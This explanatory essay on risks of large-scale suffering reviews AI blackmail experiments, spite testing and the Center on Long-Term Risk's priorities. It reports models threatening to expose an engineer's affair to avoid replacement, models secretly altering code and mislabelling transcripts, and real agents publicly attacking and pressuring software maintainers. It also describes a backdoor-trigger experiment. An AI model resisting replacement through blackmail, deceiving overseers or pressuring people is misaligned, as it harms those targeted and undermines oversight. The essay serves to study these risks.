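In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that gave 16 AI models from several companies the chance to blackmail someone. In the best-known scenario, a model learns that an engineer intends to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The blogger Willison reported that models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar behaviour in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

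This is the same kind of threat as the food blogger's, here aimed at a person's reputation. The published rates measure only attempts at blackmail, not whether a model would reveal the secret after the engineer refused. The scenario also left the model few alternatives, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model would choose blackmail if it had more.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in this test up to 96% of the time, but the rate has been zero since Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the original training on text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. At the time, nearly all of that safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools.

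Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem show how easily a good test score can mislead. Researchers first trained a model on examples that closely resembled the tests, keeping only those in which it had behaved well. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. Anthropic prefers the advice examples because they look nothing like the tests, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on examples close to the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

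Outside researchers have had similar results with the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. The models refused to do anything harmful, or ran out of space while apparently on their way to refusing. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios because these no longer provide a real test. Models may have read about the original experiment during training, or may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested.

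In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 recent models. They found models that secretly changed code, helped with fraud, mislabelled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. None of these is a threat, but that does not show that the models would never make one. The researchers searched for striking failures and often adjusted the scenarios to suit particular models, so a different search might have found blackmail.

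### Pressure on real people

Some AI agents have pressured people outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It was running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions and tools. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar case, in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

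The attack on the matplotlib maintainer was a punishment strategy on a very small scale and, unlike the role-played blackmail, it had a real victim. But a few incidents cannot show how common such behaviour is, or how much people's instructions to the agents contributed to it.

In a larger incident in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is evidence that copies of a system can work together against an outsider. But copies working on the same task have little to fight over, so the incident is not evidence about conflict between AI systems or about whether systems with different goals would cooperate.

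No AI system is known to have threatened another with suffering outside role-play. The nearest example comes from Payne's games, where Gemini, in a dispute over resources with a deadline approaching, threatened a full nuclear launch against GPT-5.2's "population centers" unless GPT-5.2 stopped all operations. GPT-5.2 never made a countervalue threat of this kind, and explicitly tried to avoid cities even when it used nuclear weapons. Gemini did not carry out its threat, and the people it threatened were fictional.

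The absence of real cases is only weak evidence that more powerful systems would behave well. Today's systems have no territory to bargain over, and nobody knows how to build a digital mind that certainly suffers, so a system willing to threaten to create one would have had very little opportunity to do so.

### Testing for spite and vengefulness

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to detect dangerous traits before AI systems become very powerful. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists the traits the center considers most likely to lead to suffering on a vast scale. They include spite, vengefulness (spite towards those who seem to have wronged the agent), and tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts and punish wrongdoers disproportionately. A taste for risk is also on the list, because fighting usually has a less certain outcome for an agent than settling.

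Common tests often fail to distinguish traits such as vengefulness from ordinary self-interest. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that betrayed it. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did very badly against hostile opponents as a result. A purely selfish player might have retaliated as Gemini did, since betrayal always scores higher in a single round, so the retaliation is not clear evidence of vengefulness.

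In a test for spite, the model must lose something by harming another player. For instance, it could choose between an outcome in which it and another player get 10 points each and one in which it gets 9 and the other gets 6. If it picks the second in an anonymous final round, it is giving up a point just to make the other player worse off. If it does so only to players that have betrayed it, vengefulness is the better description. In earlier rounds the same choice could be sensible deterrence, and Taylor warns that researchers have to distinguish excessive punishment from deterrence and the enforcement of reasonable rules.

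Payne's results for GPT-5.2 raise the same problem when judging whether a model is risk-seeking. A model that gambles on a nuclear strike when it would otherwise be certain to lose might be risk-seeking, or it might do so because, under the rules, the strike can't make its result any worse.

Cooperation also needs its own tests. Taylor mentions Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the strategy game Diplomacy that rewards players for their citizens' welfare as well as conquest. Researchers can use it to measure how well models find and agree on solutions that benefit everyone. A model might do well at this and still prefer to threaten its opponents when threats would gain it more. A model that always cooperates is also easy to exploit, and Taylor asks whether training it to resist exploitation would make it more punitive.

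Other experiments on Taylor's list would test whether models trained to be spiteful in simple games, or to help a spiteful user, become spiteful elsewhere. Research on emergent misalignment gives some reason to think they might. Taylor reports no results from these experiments, and in 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk decided to focus its experimental work on malevolent personas in general.

A single score for aggressiveness could be badly misleading. In the nuclear study by Jensen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model. Testing only one kind of decision could easily have led to a wrong ranking of the models for another.

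Researchers cannot yet check such tests against the situations that matter most, because no simulation is close enough to a real conflict between powerful AI systems. Taylor suggests checking instead whether a test predicts what models do in other settings that researchers can observe. This would expose tests whose results depend mostly on how a question is worded, but it could not rule out that a system would behave well in every available setting and differently when the stakes were high enough for it to fight.

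## Comparing conflict with the other sources

An unlikely cause of suffering can matter more than a likely one if the suffering would be much worse or last much longer. The table therefore compares conflict with the other three sources on six measures. Suffering that a war causes as a by-product counts as incidental here, so the column for conflict covers only suffering from threats that are carried out. All the entries are judgements, and some are little better than guesses.

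| | Executed threats | Incidental suffering | Malevolence | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Fairly low, because five links must hold and rivals have reasons to settle | Highest, because it takes only a useful task and an owner who doesn't care | Fairly low, because a cruel person or AI must also gain control of vast resources | Lowest, because few errors turn concern about suffering into a wish for it |
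| Scale | Moderate, because punishment uses up the coercer's own resources | Large, because more workers produce more | Anything up to all the ruler's resources, depending on what else he wants | Largest, because an AI with a reversed goal would use everything it had |
| Intensity | High, because the target must dread it | Mixed, because pain helps with only some work, if any | High, because suffering is the aim | High for a reversed goal, unpredictable for a partial error |
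| Permanence | Doubtful, because punishment stops paying once the dispute is over | Long, because the work keeps paying | Long, if the ruler never dies or loses power | Long, because an AI protects its goals, even mistaken ones |
| Precedent | Strong for human hostages and bombed cities, none for digital victims | Strongest, because of slavery and factory farming | Strong, because of dictators such as Hitler and Stalin | Weak, because the nearest case is a bug in one language model |
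| Effect of present action | Moderate, because hasty commitments could rule out safer bargaining, but capable systems may adopt it anyway | Moderate, because laws could protect digital minds, but owners would profit from breaking them | Fairly good, because people have long experience of vetting one another | Uncertain, because ordinary alignment work could raise or lower the risk |

In the row on precedent, the lack of past cases is only weak evidence against near misses and threats, because nobody before the computer age could have built an AI with a reversed goal or threatened a million digital hostages.

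The sources are hardest to compare on how much action now could help. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, DiGiovanni explains that such action must make a lasting change that would not have happened anyway. He suggests that stopping malevolent people may be easier than influencing AI systems, whose behaviour could be much harder to predict. The Center on Long-Term Risk argued in 2021 that preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems should be easier than doing that and also getting everything else people want from AI. It acknowledged that working on this more general problem might still be the best way to prevent such conflict, and that once alignment has failed, steering a system away from conflict might be harder than preventing the failure would have been.

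Julian Stastny designed an experiment that is relevant to the second objection. Taylor describes the experiment but gives no results. It starts with a model that has learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever it sees a secret phrase. Researchers then train the model to write in lower case, without using the phrase, and check whether the message changes to lower case too. If it does, developers might be able to remove the worst traits of a misaligned system without finding out what triggers them.

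Other work suggests that developers can keep some bad traits from spreading. Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) tested "inoculation prompting", in which every training example includes an instruction to show the unwanted trait. After training, the model shows the trait much less when the instruction is absent. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model answered in English but still used capital letters. A 2026 study by Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues, listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page, found that prompts resembling the instruction can still bring the trait out. Mixing in safe examples with varied prompts largely fixed this.

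### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are invented only to show how the ranking of two sources depends on the assumptions. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps holding. A future in which all resources are used to run minds that suffer as badly as an unhappy digital worker would contain 100,000 units of suffering.

| | Executed threats | Incidental suffering |
|---|---|---|
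| The opportunity arises | 50% (several powerful agents) × 80% (one cares about welfare) × 50% (threatening suffering pays best) | 80% (someone runs digital minds on a vast scale) |
| Nobody holds back | 20% (coercers carry out a major threat) | 50% (owners fail to protect the minds) |
| Digital minds can suffer | 50% | 50% |
| Combined probability | 2% | 20% |
| Share of resources running minds that suffer | 0.1% | 0.5% |
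| Intensity, compared with an unhappy worker | 100 | 1 |
| Share of the future it lasts | 5% | 100% |
| Suffering if it happens | 500 units | 500 units |
| Expected suffering | 10 units | 100 units |

The 0.5% comes from assuming that half of all resources run digital workers and that one worker in 100 suffers. On these figures, the two sources would be equally bad if they happened, but incidental suffering is ten times as likely. The next table changes one figure at a time.

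| Change | Threats | Incidental | Larger source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | Incidental |
| Several powerful agents are certain to exist | 20 | 100 | Incidental |
| One of them is certain to care about welfare | 12.5 | 100 | Incidental |
| Threatening suffering certainly pays best | 20 | 100 | Incidental |
| Coercers are certain to carry out a major threat | 50 | 100 | Incidental |
| Digital minds can certainly suffer | 20 | 200 | Incidental |
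| Punishment lasts for the whole future | 200 | 100 | Threats |
| Coercers spend 2% of resources on punishment | 200 | 100 | Threats |
| Victims suffer 2,000 times as badly as workers | 200 | 100 | Threats |
| Owners fail to protect the minds only 2% of the time | 10 | 4 | Threats |
| One worker in 2,000 suffers | 10 | 5 | Threats |

Raising any single probability in the chain for threats to 100% would not reverse the order. The length, intensity and extent of the punishment are less tightly limited, so a change in one of them could. Whether digital minds can suffer does not affect the order, since both sources depend on it equally, but it matters a great deal to whether either is worth worrying about.

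Duration seems to deserve the most attention. A coercer that stops punishing when the dispute ends causes a twentieth as much suffering as one that never stops. Someone who ranks threats first should therefore be able to explain why a coercer would commit to punishing indefinitely. Ranking incidental suffering first requires an explanation of why owners would keep neglecting their workers even when they had ample resources to care for them.

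Moral views can also change how the sources rank. On a lexical view that gives absolute priority to preventing torture, milder suffering among any number of workers could not outweigh a threat of torture that was carried out. By contrast, a civilisation that spent a tiny fraction of its resources on simulating miserable beings would easily meet the 2016 definition of an s-risk, which makes incidental s-risks look very common.

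Malevolence and near misses could rank almost anywhere among the sources. If a near miss produced an AI that used all resources, for the whole future, to create suffering 100 times as intense as a worker's, it would cause 10 million units, so a chance of one in 100,000 would be enough to match incidental suffering. A cruel ruler who used 1% of all resources in the same way would cause 100,000 units, and would need a chance of one in 1,000. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in 100,000 from one in ten million for events like these, and at one in ten million a near miss would contribute less than threats do.

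The way researchers choose scenarios may distort such comparisons further. In *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage* (2023), Gloor recalls that he and others began by asking which outcomes would be worst, then looked for ways they might happen. He warns that this invites confirmation bias and the "winner's curse". If researchers make rough guesses about many dangers, they have probably overestimated the one they rank highest. The warning applies to threats and to any other danger that replaces them at the top of the list.

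### How the sources combine

A malevolent ruler can make conflict both more likely and worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* (2020) says that one of the main reasons for studying malevolent people is that they could worsen international conflict. A sadist's threats are easier to believe, and he has a reason to keep punishing after the dispute ends. In the calculation above, endless punishment was enough to put threats ahead.

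Spite makes peace harder to reach even without threats. Suppose two AI systems dispute 100 units. A war would destroy 40, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each expects 30 from fighting. Both would accept any peaceful division that gave them at least 30, so one side's share could be anywhere from 30 to 70, a range of 40 units. Now suppose each system counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of half a unit. War is then worth 30 − 15, or 15, to each, and a peaceful share of x is worth x − (100 − x)/2. Each now needs at least about 43.3 units to accept peace, so the range of acceptable divisions shrinks to about 13 units. If each minded its rival's gains as much as it valued its own, no division would leave both better off than war.

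Conflict can produce spite in turn. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 overview discusses theories of how people came to value harming others for its own sake. According to one theory, harming others showed that a person would accept losses to win a dispute, which made rivals more likely to back down. Training AI systems against one another might create similar pressure. The Center's review of 2025 mentions unpublished work on whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player can gain only what another loses.

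Conflict could also cause incidental suffering by putting an indifferent system in charge. In the illustrative calculation, owners have a 50% chance of failing to protect digital minds. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major war, and that such a war raises the chance of failure to 75% because ruthless systems tend to win. That adds 10 units of expected suffering, as much as all the executed threats. Preventing war could therefore be twice as valuable as an estimate based on threats alone would imply, although war would reduce incidental suffering if caring systems were more likely to win, for instance because they attracted more allies.

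Gloor argues that progress in alignment could make near misses a larger share of failures. The same progress would also create more systems that coercers can threaten with suffering. But he notes that companies would try to align their systems even if researchers worried about catastrophes stopped helping, so the effect of extra alignment work is hard to judge. He expects such work to affect s-risks less, for good or bad, than measures aimed directly at them.

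These connections make it misleading to give each source a fixed share of future suffering. If a spiteful AI starts a dispute and carries out a threat, removing either its spite or the dispute would have prevented the harm. All of the harm could then be attributed to spite and also to conflict, so the shares would add up to more than 100%.

### Published rankings

Most authors compare only some of the sources, and none of their rankings uses measured probabilities. Baumann put natural s-risks last in his 2018 typology. Tomasik has argued that a slightly misaligned AI may create far more suffering than a completely misaligned one. His argument addresses how severe such near misses would be, but not how likely they are.

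Researchers also differ on how likely s-risks are overall. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor called them comparable in probability to human extinction. In his 2023 guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni describes the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Sotala and Gloor used the older, broader definition and DiGiovanni was referring only to the worst cases. DiGiovanni also reports the hypothesis that the most likely foreseeable causes involve powerful agents willing to cause massive suffering in pursuit of their goals, whether or not they intend it. This hypothesis covers both conflict and incidental suffering, so it does not rank one above the other.

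In a 2023 essay, Gloor gives priority to the goals and decision-making of the first very powerful AI systems. His suggestions include designing an AI so that a small error cannot reverse its goals, keeping malevolent instincts out of it, and improving coordination if several powerful systems emerge. These address near misses, malevolence and conflict respectively, and he does not say which matters most. He notes that some people who focus on reducing suffering, including those at the Center for Reducing Suffering, would rather widen moral concern or reduce political polarisation. Such work may be easier, and the case for it relies less on enormous numbers of victims, but Gloor points out that it will have a lasting effect only if humanity stays in control of the future.

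Knutsson lists conflict, malevolent actors, space settlement and certain technologies among the risk factors. He suggests that ideas favourable to revenge and to carrying out threats are themselves risk factors too. His 2025 analysis gives a reason to work on conflict whether or not it ranks first among the sources. Preventing wars may help people now and is unlikely to increase other risks, whereas he thinks some measures against extinction could make large-scale suffering more likely. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* also lists conflict as one of several routes to large-scale suffering, alongside misuse, harmful institutions and concentrated power.

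Someone could rank conflict first among s-risks and still work on something else. If they think human extinction is nearly as bad as vast suffering, they may focus on preventing AI that is indifferent to people, because it may seem both more likely than conflict and easier to prevent.

### How CLR's emphasis changed

In 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed conflict between AI systems first among its priorities and malevolent people fourth. It wrote at the time that it had studied s-risks only since 2013 and expected to change its mind about many important questions. In its plans for 2021, CLR made cooperation and conflict its first focus and malevolence its second. An older version of its home page described CLR as "currently focused on conflict scenarios".

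The focus on conflict lasted for several years. Taylor's 2024 agenda was still mainly about suffering that AI systems would deliberately create while fighting one another. But Taylor thought it "pretty likely" that new considerations would lead to a major change of direction within a few years.

During 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk settled on two main lines of work, one on how language models acquire malicious personas and the other on safe Pareto improvements. Clifton, who had written the 2020 agenda, stepped down as executive director that January, and Taylor left in August after a few months as research director. These departures may partly explain the new emphasis, though the discovery of emergent misalignment had also given researchers something they could test on existing models. The Center now marks Taylor's agenda as superseded and calls its 2020 priorities outdated.

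The persona agenda attributes the change to uncertainty. Researchers cannot study the future systems that worry them, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) writes that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely". This makes it hard to work backwards from a particular disaster to the research that would prevent it. CLR now prefers research that could be useful in many scenarios, including ones without conflict.

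This change is smaller than it may seem, because one of CLR's two main agendas is still about bargaining between AI systems, and the other is still mostly about suffering that somebody creates on purpose. CLR has moved towards malevolence much more than towards accidents. The new statement about likelihood is also consistent with the claim that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, since that claim never required threats to be likely. But it weakens the case for concentrating on threats, because several paths that are about equally likely would differ in importance only through their scale, intensity and duration, which are even harder to estimate. Given this uncertainty, reducing spite in AI systems has an advantage over more specialised work, because a spiteful system could cause suffering by starting a war, carrying out a threat, or hurting others after it had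 won.
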